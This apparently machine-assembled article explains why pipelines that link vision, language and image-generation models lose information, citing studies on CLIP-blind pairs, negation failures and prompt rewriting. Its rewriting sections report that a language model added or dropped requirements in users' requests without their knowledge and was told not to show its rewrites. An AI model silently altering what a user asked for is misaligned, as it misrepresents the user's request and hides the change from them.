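# Reliability of AI systems that connect separate vision, language and image-generation models

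## How separate vision, language and image-generation models are connected

Many AI products that read and make pictures consist of several models, each trained for one kind of conversion: from picture to text, from text to text, or from text to picture. A user who uploads a photograph and asks for a changed version may set three of them to work. One describes the photograph, another works out from the description what to draw, and a third draws it. Each trained model in such a system is a *component*, and a *hand-off* is the passing of one component's output to another as input. In a *separate-model system* the components went through training independently and exchange only outputs. A *unified model* uses the same weights, wholly or largely, both to read images and to produce them. (Weights are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts.)

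How well the final image matches the request depends on both how well each model performs and what information it passes to the next. A model can do its own task well and still cause a wrong result if its output omits information the next model needs.

### What the components take in and put out

A *describer* takes an image, often with a question about it, and produces text such as a caption, a list of objects or an answer. A *language model* takes text and produces text. An *image generator* takes text, sometimes together with images, and produces an image. An *orchestrator* decides which component runs next and what input it receives. It may be an ordinary program but is often the language model itself. The roles can overlap because many large language models now accept images directly and so act as their own describers.

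A model's *internal state* consists of the many intermediate numbers, called activations, that it computes while it works. A describer typically divides a photograph into patches and computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each. These vectors can carry information about color, texture and position that the caption leaves out. In a separate-model system, the describer passes on only the caption, so a language model that receives "a red mug" cannot check how close the describer came to writing "a red candle".

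Inside an image generator, a text encoder splits the prompt into short pieces and turns each into a vector that also reflects the surrounding words. The part that draws the image receives only these vectors. So if two prompts produce nearly the same vectors, the generator will treat them as nearly the same request, even if they look very different to a reader.

Diffusion models, a widely used family of image generators, make pictures by removing noise. They start from random noise. At each step, a network takes the current noisy picture $x_t$, the step number $t$ and the text vectors $c$, and estimates the noise in the picture, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$. The program removes part of the estimated noise and repeats the step, usually some tens of times, until a clean picture remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture, even from the same prompt.

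Autoregressive generation is an alternative to diffusion. The model produces an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it, much as a language model produces a sentence.

### Degrees of coupling

The loosest way to join two models is to pass only text between them. Developers take an existing model that describes images and send its descriptions to an existing image generator. Neither model needs more training, and a developer can replace either one in an afternoon. The image generator receives only the text, with no other information from the model that wrote it.

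A trained connector links two models more closely than text does. It is a small network that converts one model's vectors into vectors that another model can take as input. LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, uses a connector to feed vectors from an image encoder into a language model. The language model can then use visual detail that was never put into words, as long as the connector has learned to carry it over. However, information flows only from the encoder to the language model, which still has no record of how the encoder produced its vectors.

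Beyond this point, models begin to share weights. *The Telephone Game* (Mollah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems that both interpret and generate images into three classes by how much of their weights they share.

Their decoupled class consists of independently trained components put together into a pipeline. For their tests they paired LLaVA, for turning images into text, with SDXL, a diffusion model, for turning text into images. SDXL receives LLaVA's caption and has no other access to the original picture. (LLaVA has a connector inside it, and the pair is still decoupled, because only text passes between the two.)

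In the partially shared class, one network reads pictures and text, produces both text and visual features, and passes the features to a dedicated image generator. Mollah and colleagues tested one example, BLIP3-o, which generates images with a diffusion model. Because the generator receives the features as vectors, a detail can reach it without being put into words. The generator has its own weights, and this arrangement does not require it to return anything except the picture.

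Shared-weight models use a single network, typically a transformer decoder (the design behind most language models), both to understand images and to generate them. The study included five: BAGEL, two versions of Janus, Show-o and VILA-U. When such a model processes an image and then generates one in the same sequence, the activations from the first step can feed directly into the second, with no hand-off between trained components. Some of these models use one visual encoder for both tasks, while others use a separate encoder for each. Models in this class can also behave differently. BAGEL preserved meaning well over repeated cycles of describing and redrawing images, while VILA-U lost it quickly.

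The classes describe what *can* pass between reading and drawing. Whether a given detail does pass is a matter for measurement.

### One request, followed through a text-only chain

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of an oak desk. An open laptop sits in the middle, with a red mug to its right, a lamp behind it and a notebook in front. The user writes, "redraw this with the red mug left of the laptop and no lamp".

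The orchestrator first sends the photograph to the describer, which might return "A wooden desk with an open laptop, a red mug and a desk lamp." This is a good caption, but it omits the notebook, the kind of wood and the position of everything on the desk.

Next, the language model combines the caption and the user's message into a prompt: "A wooden desk with an open laptop and a red mug to the left of the laptop. There is no lamp on the desk." It never received the photograph, so it cannot detect that the caption left out the notebook.

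The image generator then encodes the prompt and produces a picture of a desk by denoising. It does not receive the photograph either, so the desk it draws will match the user's only in the few details given by "a wooden desk with an open laptop". The prompt it encodes also includes the word "lamp", although the user asked for a picture without one.

Finally, the system shows the picture, and the language model adds a line such as "Here is your desk, with the lamp removed." In a text-only chain, the language model writes that line without any information about the picture, unless the orchestrator first sends the picture back through the describer.

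The user then writes, "same desk, but make the mug blue". The generator retains nothing from the previous turn, so the language model has to describe the desk again in a complete new prompt, using only the text of the conversation. If the new prompt omits that the mug stands to the left of the laptop, or that there is no lamp, no later component can restore that condition. Even if the language model repeats the old prompt exactly, changing only "red" to "blue", the generator will start from a new sample of noise and produce a different desk.

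Many systems add to this basic design by passing the photograph to a generator that can edit images. This removes some of these problems but leaves others, because the language model still writes the edit instruction.

The desk also shows what it takes for such a system to be reliable. The first message sets four requirements: the mug is red, it stands left of the laptop, there is no lamp, and the rest is still this user's desk. The *reliability* of a system is the share of requests whose final output meets every stated requirement. For $N$ requests, with $r_{ij}$ equal to 1 if the output for request $i$ meets requirement $j$ and 0 if it does not,

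$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j} r_{ij}.$$

This standard is strict because a system must meet all four requirements. If it met each one 90% of the time, and the failures were independent, it would get the whole request right in $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of cases. Real failures are probably not independent, so the figure only illustrates how fast small error rates add up. Checking for "still this user's desk" also requires judging which details count, and two careful people could disagree about the notebook.

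Fréchet Inception Distance, a common score for image generators, compares the overall distribution of generated images with that of real ones. Mollah and colleagues point out that a model can do well on it with attractive pictures that ignore the prompt. GenEval, another common score, checks more directly whether images match the prompt. It uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colors and positions, then averages the accuracy over these separate tasks. A high average doesn't show how often an image meets every condition in a prompt that combines several.

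### From tool-calling to "native" generation

The chain above resembles systems that researchers built in 2023, when ChatGPT handled only text. Microsoft researchers presented Visual ChatGPT in March of that year. Its language model called separate vision models to caption, edit or draw pictures, and kept track of the pictures by file name. Researchers at Zhejiang University and Microsoft followed within weeks with HuggingGPT. Its language model split a request into tasks, chose a model for each from the descriptions on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, and wrote up the results.

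OpenAI brought the arrangement to a mass audience in October 2023, when it put its image generator DALL-E 3 inside ChatGPT. Users wrote to the language model, which wrote the prompt for DALL-E 3. The newsletter Interconnects later wrote that the gap between the prompt rewriting and the generator made it hard to pin down the cause of a well-known failure, in which a user who asked for no elephants got elephants. As with the desk lamp, the fault could lie in the prompt the language model wrote or in how the generator handled it, and the user sees only the picture.

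On March 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with image generation by GPT-4o, its main model at the time. Google had released a similar function for its Gemini model shortly before, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) called GPT-4o "a natively multimodal model", and its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) placed the new function "deep in the architecture" of that model. The addendum's full text described DALL-E as a diffusion model and the new generator as an autoregressive one. OpenAI promised that GPT-4o would be able to use everything it had learned when generating images.

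### Products in late 2026

OpenAI has released new image models quickly since then. OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) announced GPT Image 1.5 in December 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) introduced a thinking mode, which adds reasoning, web search and other tools to image generation. Version 2.5 followed on September 8, 2026, as the faster Flare and the more precise Sunburst. By then, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Version 2.6 added animated pictures and saved reference images on November 4, as ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026) reported. OpenAI has shut down the original GPT Image 1.

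For developers, at least, there is still a hand-off between the language model and the image generator. In OpenAI's sample code, GPT-6.2 Astra handles the conversation and calls GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst as a tool, and OpenAI bills for the two separately. The language model determines when to generate an image and rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it.

In OpenAI's example of such a rewriting, the user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which doesn't make clear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". The language model introduced both details, and the image model receives them as if they were part of the request, though they may well match what the user wanted.

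Unlike in the text-only chain, the image model here can take pictures as well as text. It can also edit a picture from earlier in the conversation, so the second request about the desk doesn't have to start from scratch. Version 2.6 can also use pictures from previous conversations. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Images 2.6 update can bring your photos to life*, the reviewer saved a photo of his cat under the name Chester and then asked for an animation of Chester on the moon. He got one, but the cat's ears stuck out through the space helmet.

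The same products also connect the image model to other models, regardless of how the image model works internally. When a developer asks for a drawing in the editable SVG format, the system first makes a reference image, and an "authoring model" then produces the SVG from it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* also describes checks based on language models that screen a request before it reaches the generator, and a separate monitoring model that inspects input pictures and the finished image.

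xAI and OpenRouter offer similar arrangements. At xAI, the language model decides when to call an Imagine image model, writes the prompt and picks the aspect ratio. It can also generate and then edit a picture within one request. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, lets any language model send a description to an image generator and get back a link to the finished picture. The default generator is GPT-Image-2.6 Flare, so a language model from another company can direct Flare using only text, even though the two have no training in common.

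Google sells its image models under the name Nano Banana. Early in 2026 it announced Nano Banana 2, also called Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. The second name places the model in the Gemini family, but it is only weak evidence that the model shares weights with other Gemini models.

OpenAI claims that version 2.5 is better at changing only what the user asked for and at keeping earlier edits in place over several turns, both of which the desk requests require. The launch post supports these claims with demonstration videos and a customer's praise, but gives no error rates for either ability. OpenAI is more cautious in its developer guide, where it warns that its image models may have difficulty placing elements precisely and may fail to keep recurring characters or brand elements consistent from one picture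 to the next.

### What outsiders can know about the coupling

A company might use "native" for any of the three classes that Mollah and colleagues distinguish: one network that produces both words and pictures, a language model whose features steer an attached diffusion model, or, more loosely, a separate image model built into the same app. These designs differ greatly in what information the image generator can use, and a user cannot easily tell them apart.

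OpenAI's statements about GPT-4o rule out some designs but leave many possible. The phrase "one big autoregressive transformer" in the launch post is handwriting on a whiteboard in a sample picture, and in the Swedish edition, *Vi presenterar bildgenerering med 4o*, the sentence begins with "Suppose", so it does not confirm the model's design. Outside analysts had to guess. heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* offered hypotheses drawn from "sparse information" and warned that its analysis rested on assumptions. Interconnects reported as the best guess that GPT-4o makes a first pass autoregressively and then passes the result to a diffusion model, which would make it a combination of two generators. More systematic studies, such as *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), also had to work from the images the model produced.

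The later models are, if anything, harder to classify. The system card for version 2.5 covers where the data came from and how OpenAI filtered it, but doesn't describe the architecture. The card for 2.0 doesn't either, and neither card repeats the claim that image generation sits inside a language model. OpenAI's March 2025 description of GPT-4o therefore can't be assumed to apply to Sunburst or Flare, which may share a great deal with a language model or very little.

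Developers can inspect part of the exchange because the image generation tool returns the revised prompt with the picture. In the desk example, they can check whether the revised prompt still contains "left of the laptop". If it does and the mug is still on the right, the fault is probably in the image model or its non-text inputs.

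## What is lost when one model passes a description to another

A revised prompt shows a developer what text reached the image model, but not what the text left out. *Hand-off loss* is the information about the original content that a single message from one component to the next fails to carry. For example, the caption "A wooden desk with an open laptop, a red mug and a desk lamp" omits the notebook in the photograph and the position of every object. *Context loss* occurs when a component fails because it never received information that the system already had in a form it could send. If the conversation contains "left of the laptop" and the language model leaves those words out of its second prompt, the missing position is a context loss. Both losses occur when an image generator accepts pictures but the orchestrator sends it only the caption, because the caption omits the notebook and the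 orchestrator did not send the photograph that shows it.

### The limit set by the message

Information theory puts a ceiling on what can survive a hand-off. Let $X$ be the photograph, $Y$ the text that reaches the image generator and $Z$ the finished picture. The *mutual information* $I(X;Y)$ is the amount, in bits, by which knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the photograph. (One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities.) In a text-only chain the finished picture depends on the photograph only through the text, so $X$ leads to $Y$ and $Y$ alone leads to $Z$. The *data-processing inequality* then holds:

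$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

In words, the finished picture cannot contain more information about the photograph than the text did. The proof is short. The information that $Y$ and $Z$ together give about $X$ splits up in two ways:

$$I(X;Y) + I(X;Z \mid Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y \mid Z).$$

The term $I(X;Z \mid Y)$ is the information the picture adds about $X$ for someone who already has the text. It is zero because the generator received only the text. The last term cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

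Suppose the generator already has a list of the five objects on the desk: a laptop, a mug, a lamp, a notebook and a pen. Each object has one of 16 positions and one of 8 colors, all equally likely and independent. A position takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits to specify and a color takes $\log_2 8 = 3$, so describing all five objects takes $5 \times 7 = 35$ bits, enough to distinguish about 34 billion possible arrangements.

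A caption that gives the color of each of the five objects on a desk (3 bits each), but places each only on the "left" or "right" (1 bit each), carries $5 \times (3 + 1) = 20$ bits. Each object still has 8 possible positions, so $8^5 = 32{,}768$ different arrangements fit the caption. The generator has to fill in the missing 15 bits, and if it picks uniformly at random, it has a 1 in 32,768 chance of drawing the right desk.

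Real generators fill in missing details with whatever was common in their training pictures, rather than guessing uniformly. This helps when the user's desk is ordinary. If each object were in its most common remaining position half the time, a generator that always chose that position would get all five right in 1 case out of 32. This is consistent with the inequality, because there is less to communicate about an ordinary desk. For the same reason, "the Mona Lisa" can be an excellent caption. The generator does worse with an unusual desk, and the error is easy to miss because the result looks like a normal desk.

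The inequality also doesn't show that a given task needs the lost information. Someone who wants a watercolor of "a desk like mine" may not need any of the 15 lost bits, while someone who asks for the same desk without the lamp needs most of them. And the inequality doesn't guarantee that the next component will use the 20 bits it receives.

### Different pictures, nearly identical vectors

Some information is lost before the describer produces any text. Many describers used the image encoder from CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained together so that a picture and its caption would get similar vectors. Many image generators used CLIP's text encoder, so CLIP's weaknesses could affect both the describer and the generator in a chain.

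*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for "CLIP-blind pairs", visibly different pictures to which CLIP gives nearly the same vector. It compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder that learned from pictures alone, and kept pairs whose cosine similarity (1 means that two vectors point the same way) was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. The resulting test, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model scores on a pair only if it gets both questions right, so guessing gives 25%.

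People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Of the models tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing on pairs of questions. The failures fell into nine patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. Larger CLIP models improved only on color and appearance, and on state and condition. Two image-describing models that used CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. A second model that uses the same encoder to check the caption might well miss the same details.

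An encoder can still keep a detail when its summary vectors for two pictures are nearly identical. CLIP compares pictures using one summary vector for each, but its encoder also produces a vector for every patch of the picture. Li, Koh and Du (2024) compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same frozen encoder but reads all the patch vectors, in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*. On pairs of pictures that differed only in whether one object was left or right of another, CLIP matched 1.9% of pairs to the right captions and LLaVA-1.5 matched 93.2%. When they trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the summary vector, it matched 8.7%, compared with 68.9% for a similar version that received the patch vectors.

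So the patch vectors had kept the position. They may not keep everything, since LLaVA-1.5 got only 36% of pairs right on a version of MMVP, compared with 14% for CLIP. But at least some of the information that seems to be lost in the encoder is still there and just isn't extracted.

The question put to the model also matters. In another experiment, Li, Koh and Du converted LLaVA-1.5 into an encoder that summarizes each picture in one vector. It matched 95.1% of the left/right pairs when its prompt included the relevant question, and none when it didn't. They didn't test captions, but the result suggests that an orchestrator would do better to ask "where is the mug relative to the laptop?" than to request a general description, which might omit the mug's position.

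### Different sentences, nearly identical vectors

The same thing can happen to text on its way into the image generator. The method for finding CLIP-blind pairs came from earlier work on sentences, *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023). That paper built a system called MultiMon around "erroneous agreement", in which two inputs with different meanings produce the same output. At least one of those outputs must be wrong, so the method can find errors without knowing the right answer or generating any images.

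MultiMon first searches a large collection of sentences for pairs that CLIP's text encoder treats as nearly the same but DistilRoBERTa, a separate language encoder, treats as different. "A table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" are one such pair. It then gives 150 of the pairs to a language model, which describes the general kinds of failure they show. Finally, a language model writes new pairs from each description, and MultiMon checks whether CLIP confuses those too.

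With GPT-4 in this role, MultiMon found 14 systematic failures:

- negation, and the presence or absence of objects
- quantifiers such as "few" and "many", and exact numbers
- spatial relations
- who does what to whom ("the cat chases the dog")
- attributes such as color and size
- the age, sex or species of the subject
- the time of an event, the state of an action and its intensity
- words with several meanings, near-synonyms and other subtle differences of wording

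(The list groups some of the 14 together.) For 12 of the 14, at least half of the newly written pairs also got very similar vectors. GPT-4 seems to have found most of the 14 in the data, because it came up with only 2 of them without the example pairs.

Tong and colleagues then checked whether the confusion led to wrong pictures. They ran 100 of MultiMon's pairs through Midjourney 5.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion, and judged the pictures without knowing which pairs came from MultiMon. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of the pairs, against about 20% for pairs from a version of the system that skipped the search for erroneous agreement. Failure rates were around 70% in a small test on DALL-E 3 and on DeepFloyd, which uses a different text encoder called T5, so changing the encoder evidently didn't remove the problem.

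### Negation in newer models

Most of the generators in those two studies are now obsolete, but newer ones still handle negation poorly. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) pairs prompts such as "a desk without a lamp" with positive counterparts and scores how strongly a generator responds to the negation. Open-weights models scored below 0.038. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image reached about 0.09, which is still low.

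The models almost never reversed the prompt by drawing the lamp only when told to leave it out. In 8–19% of cases they drew the unwanted thing under both prompts, and in a further 9–25% they only partly suppressed it. Most of the remaining cases showed the concept too weakly to classify, which may also lower the scores. Only 4,290 of the more than 900,000 images came from the two closed models, and OpenAI's has since had several successors. The result is good evidence that strong generators still had trouble with negation at the end of 2025, but weaker evidence about the newest ones.

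Part of the cause may lie beyond the text encoder. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark of 4,800 prompts that mix things to include with things to leave out, reports that giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 a text encoder designed to handle negation raised accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The paper concludes that negation is a separate failure mode. But this result doesn't rule out the old encoder as a cause, because Stable Diffusion had learned to draw from that encoder's vectors. Tong and colleagues had already warned that repairing CLIP would help little unless developers retrained the generators that depend on it.

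Models that read images have trouble with negation as well. *Evaluating and Enhancing Negation Comprehension in Remote Sensing MLLMs* (2026) reports that accuracy dropped significantly on negated questions across 20 models in an earlier test called NegVQA. *HANCLIP* (2026) describes many modern CLIP-type encoders as close to chance on negated captions. Its training method raised the accuracy of one of them, LongCLIP, only from 35.3% to 40.8% on a multiple-choice test.

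### Failures that describers and generators share

If the models at both ends of a chain are weak at the same things, neither can make up for the other. Basappa, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *AMVICC*, tested for such shared weaknesses by turning each of MMVP's 300 questions into two prompts for image generators. The "implicit" prompt gives the general scene, such as a dog in grass, and the "explicit" prompt adds the detail that the question is about, such as the dog looking to the right.

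They gave the original questions to 11 describers, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.2 90B, and gave the prompts to three generators. GPT-4 graded the describers' answers, and people judged the pictures. As in MMVP, a pair counts as correct only if both halves are right. The table shows the share of correct pairs; the generators' results are for the explicit prompts. The number of pairs in each category is calculated from the published percentages.

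| Category | Pairs | Describers (mean of 11) | DALL·E 3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity and count | 12 | 56% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| Position and relation | 16 | 52% | 56% | 81% | 13% |
| Orientation and direction | 15 | 57% | 40% | 93% | 20% |
| State and condition | 27 | 63% | 56% | 89% | 26% |
| Presence of specific features | 35 | 80% | 57% | 74% | 40% |
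| Text | 7 | 67% | 43% | 57% | 14% |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 9 | 58% | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Structure and physical traits | 15 | 69% | 80% | 93% | 47% |
| Color and appearance | 14 | 75% | 86% | 93% | 64% |

Counting is the clearest shared weakness. Basappa and colleagues treat a pair score below 70% as a failure, and by that standard all three generators and 10 of the 11 describers failed at counting. The describers did slightly worse on position, where 10 again failed, but the generator Gemini 2.5 Flash Image passed. All three generators failed to write text reliably, while 8 of the 11 describers could read it. The generators did better than the describers on viewpoint, on average.

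Other failures were specific to particular models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large failed in every category, and Grok 4 was the only describer to get fewer than 80% of the individual color questions right. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image failed only at counting and text. But the human judges noticed that all three generators often drew things they should have left out, especially when the prompt contained "no" or "without". None of the three could produce a keyboard with its Z key hidden, a task that requires the generator to work out for itself how to hide the key.

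The models that describe images have become much better since MMVP came out. Those tested got an average of 64% of pairs right across the categories, and Llama 3.2 90B scored highest with 84%. They all date from 2024 or 2025, so the flagship models of late 2026 may do better.

Single cells of the table are weak evidence. The text category, for example, has only seven pairs, so one pair moves a score by 14 points. The comparison between columns is also uneven, because the describers were tested on photographs that MMVP's creators chose for confusing CLIP, while the generators got short prompts that weren't selected for difficulty. Describers and generators may also fail in the same category for different reasons. A describer may miscount because its encoder blurs small objects together, and a generator because nothing in the drawing process keeps track of the number of objects. Whatever the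 cause, a count can change at either step of a chain, and each further round of describing and redrawing gives it another chance to change.

### What a richer message adds

The simplest remedy is a longer caption. In the 35-bit example, naming one of the 16 positions for each object, instead of "left" or "right", would supply all 15 missing bits. Words describe colors, counts and positions quite well, but they describe a particular face or the grain of the oak much less well. A longer caption helps only if the describer gets the details right and the generator follows them. *NegT2IBench* notes that prompts get harder as they mention more objects.

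A longer prompt doesn't necessarily give the next model more useful information. Basappa and colleagues had GPT-5 reword 40 prompts for DALL·E 3 to add context clues, and accuracy didn't improve. In one category it fell from 100% to 75% of pairs. This is weak evidence against longer prompts, because the original wording already scored 100% in most of the categories they tried, leaving little room for improvement.

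A layout gives each object a box with coordinates. In the example, it would specify every position and show the number of mugs, because three mugs need three boxes. It can also indicate that there is no lamp, without using the word, by having no box for one, although the generator may still add a lamp because so many pictures of desks have one. A scene graph lists objects and the relations between them, such as "mug, left of, laptop". It specifies who is doing what to whom, which a text encoder may confuse, but leaves distances and sizes open unless someone adds them. Both formats need a generator that can accept them, and neither describes the grain of the wood.

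A reference image supplies more information than any other single addition. The generator receives the photograph as well as the text, so the finished picture can include details that no caption mentions, such as the notebook. However, the generator still has to encode the photograph, which may lose some detail, and the photograph can't show what the user wants changed. An instruction such as "Move the mug to the left and remove the lamp" still has to be passed as text, so the problems with negation and spatial relations remain.

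Trained connectors pass vectors between models instead of words. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of LLaVA whose image encoder produces 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or about 590,000 numbers per picture. Even if most of those numbers are redundant, they can hold far more detail than a caption of a dozen words. LLaVA's connector keeps all 576 vectors, but Qwen2.5-VL compresses them to 144 and Idefics2 to 64.

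To see what the conversion does, Li, Tang and colleagues took each picture's nearest neighbors, the pictures with the most similar vectors, before and after the connector. For a picture $x$, the overlap is

$$R(x,k) = \frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x,k) \cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k},$$

where $N(x,k)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbors. A connector that left the relations between pictures alone would score 1. LLaVA and Idefics2 kept only about half of the neighbors, and Qwen2.5-VL kept about a tenth.

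Image search suffered less than this disturbance would suggest, and for one model it improved. The team used the vectors to search for pictures of the same bird species and counted how often a correct one appeared in the top five. After the vectors passed through the connector, the rate fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2. For Qwen2.5-VL, whose neighbors were disturbed most, it rose from 11.7% to 26.4%.

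The data-processing inequality applies to connectors too, so Qwen2.5-VL's connector can't have added information about the birds. It must have put the information into a form that the search could use better. LLaVA-1.5's success with CLIP's patch vectors has the same explanation. The inequality covers all the information in a message, however hard it is to extract, but the next component can only use what it can extract, so a drop in performance doesn't directly measure hand-off loss.

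A second experiment tried to locate the loss within a picture. The researchers trained a network to reconstruct the original patch vectors from the connector's output, and treated badly reconstructed patches as places where detail had been lost. When asked for the fifth number in one photograph, LLaVA answered "18". The number was 8, and its patches were among the ten worst reconstructed. LLaVA tended to be less accurate when the patches that mattered for the answer were badly reconstructed, but the correlations were weak, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship. The researchers also acknowledge that the network may fail to reconstruct detail that the connector did pass on.

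Developers can also give the connector more visual information. *Eyes Wide Shut?* interleaved DINOv2's vectors with CLIP's, which raised the original LLaVA's score on MMVP from 5.5% to 16.7%. LLaVA-1.5 improved much less, from 24.7% to 28.0%. Li, Koh and Du raised LLaVA-1.5's score by about 6 points without a new encoder, by changing how it chose its words so that the picture had more influence.

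A chain that uses connectors is less convenient than a text-only one, because each connector works only between the models it was trained for. A developer who replaces one of those models will usually have to retrain the connector.

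## How later steps lose the earlier conversation

On the second turn, the desk user writes, "same desk, but make the mug blue". By then the system has stored the photograph, its caption, the first request, the first prompt and the first picture. If the orchestrator sends the image generator only "a desk with a blue mug", the generator has no record of the photograph, the instruction to leave out the lamp, or the first picture.

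This is a context loss to the extent that the orchestrator could have sent the missing details. It could always have sent "no lamp" and "left of the laptop", but the two pictures count only if the generator accepts images. How much the generator lacks depends on the design:

| Design | What the generator receives on the second turn | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Latest instruction only | "same desk, but make the mug blue" | Which desk "same" refers to, and every earlier requirement |
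| Rewritten prompt | "A wooden desk with an open laptop and a blue mug to the left of the laptop. There is no lamp on the desk." | Whatever the rewrite omits, and details that only the pictures show |
| Full text history | Both messages, the caption and the first prompt | Details that only the pictures show, such as the notebook |
| Full history with earlier images | The same text, the photograph and the first picture | Nothing that the system has stored |

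A generator with the full text history still has to infer that "blue" replaces "red" while "no lamp" still applies. Adding the pictures creates another conflict, because the photograph shows a lamp and the first generated picture, if correct, does not.

Instructions to leave something out are especially easy to lose. A picture of a desk without a lamp looks the same whether the user asked for no lamps or never mentioned them. If the user later asks for cozy evening light, a component that receives only that request and the latest picture may well add a lamp.

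### How a language model rewrites a request

ChatGPT used the rewritten-prompt design when it gained DALL-E 3 in 2023. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), classifiers and blocklists screened the user's message. GPT-4 then wrote a new prompt, DALL-E 3 generated an image from it, and another classifier checked the image.

OpenAI had GPT-4 rewrite image requests for several reasons. Users' requests were often vague, so GPT-4 added details to make the picture more interesting. It also enforced OpenAI's rules by removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms. Because the people in early test pictures were mostly white, young and female, OpenAI tuned the rewriting to specify a wider range of people.

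In *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) used his browser's developer tools to see what happened on later turns. The image tool accepted text prompts, a picture size and, optionally, seeds, which are numbers that fix the random noise from which a picture starts. It could not take an earlier picture as input.

Willison asked for a posh pelican watching the Monaco Grand Prix, received four pictures, and then typed "More like the first one please". The prompt for the first picture had placed the pelican on a railing, but none of the four new prompts mentioned a railing. DALL-E 3 had no access to the first picture, so a railing could reappear only by chance.

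Reusing the seed partly solved this problem. When Willison asked for bow ties on two characters and gave the old picture's seed, ChatGPT resent the old prompt with the bow ties added, along with the same seed. The new picture was close to the old one, but the boats in the background had changed and an unrequested top hat had appeared. One example can't show how often this worked, but evidently a system can preserve much of a picture without sending it back.

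Users could read the rewritten prompts by clicking on the pictures, but they had to know to look, because ChatGPT's hidden instructions forbade it to list the prompts in its reply. Google's version can be harder to inspect. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* lists several versions of Imagen, Google's image generator, that rewrite prompts by default. The service returns the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. A developer who writes a longer prompt to spell out every requirement may therefore be unable to check whether the rewrite kept them.

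### What a rewrite can add, drop or contradict

*Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) compares short requests with DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts. "Generate a banana" became a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background. "A group of rich people" became "a diverse group" in front of a mansion, while a typical rewrite of "rich people" added a ballroom and did not mention diversity. A small change in the user's wording thus added or removed a requirement for diversity without the user's knowledge.

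Rewriting the prompt could also remove details the user had asked for. Under the hidden instructions that Willison examined, ChatGPT had to replace references to specific people with generic descriptions, even if the user wanted the prompt left unchanged. It also had to replace titles that might identify someone, so "king" became "public figure".

OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could alter the meaning of a prompt. In early versions, the rewriting sometimes added people to a scene or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. An added pedestrian would contradict a request for an empty street.

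However, the image generator also adds details. Baum and Villasenor requested "a successful person" 20 times and got 20 pictures of people who appeared to be young white men. The rewritten prompts had added the office towers and tailored suits, but none of them mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, so those details came from the image generator.

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how much prompt rewriting worsens results when a user wants something specific. The researchers randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2, to DALL-E 3 with its normal rewriting, or to DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave prompts alone. The 1,893 people in the final sample each made at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture. No attempt carried over information from the one before. The researchers scored each prompt by generating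 ten pictures from it and averaging their CLIP similarity to the target.

When GPT-4 rewrote participants' prompts, it erased 58% of the improvement that DALL-E 3 otherwise brought over DALL-E 2. About half of the full improvement had come from people adapting their prompts to the better model. Rewriting probably made adapting harder, because a participant who changed one word couldn't tell whether the new picture reflected that word or something GPT-4 had added.

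The results held up under a second measure of similarity. The hidden instruction didn't stop all rewriting, so the full loss may be larger than 58%. But the task rewarded exact copying, and unrequested details do the most harm in that kind of task. Someone who types "a banana" and wants an attractive picture may be better off with the rewrite.

### When the user asks to leave something out

A rewrite that faithfully keeps "no lamp" may still fail, given how poorly image generators handle negation.

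In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, nine human annotators checked pictures from two open-weights models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, without seeing the prompts. They found the negated content visible in 87.3% of the pictures made from negated prompts. The pictures for the positive and negated versions of each prompt started from the same noise and usually looked much alike.

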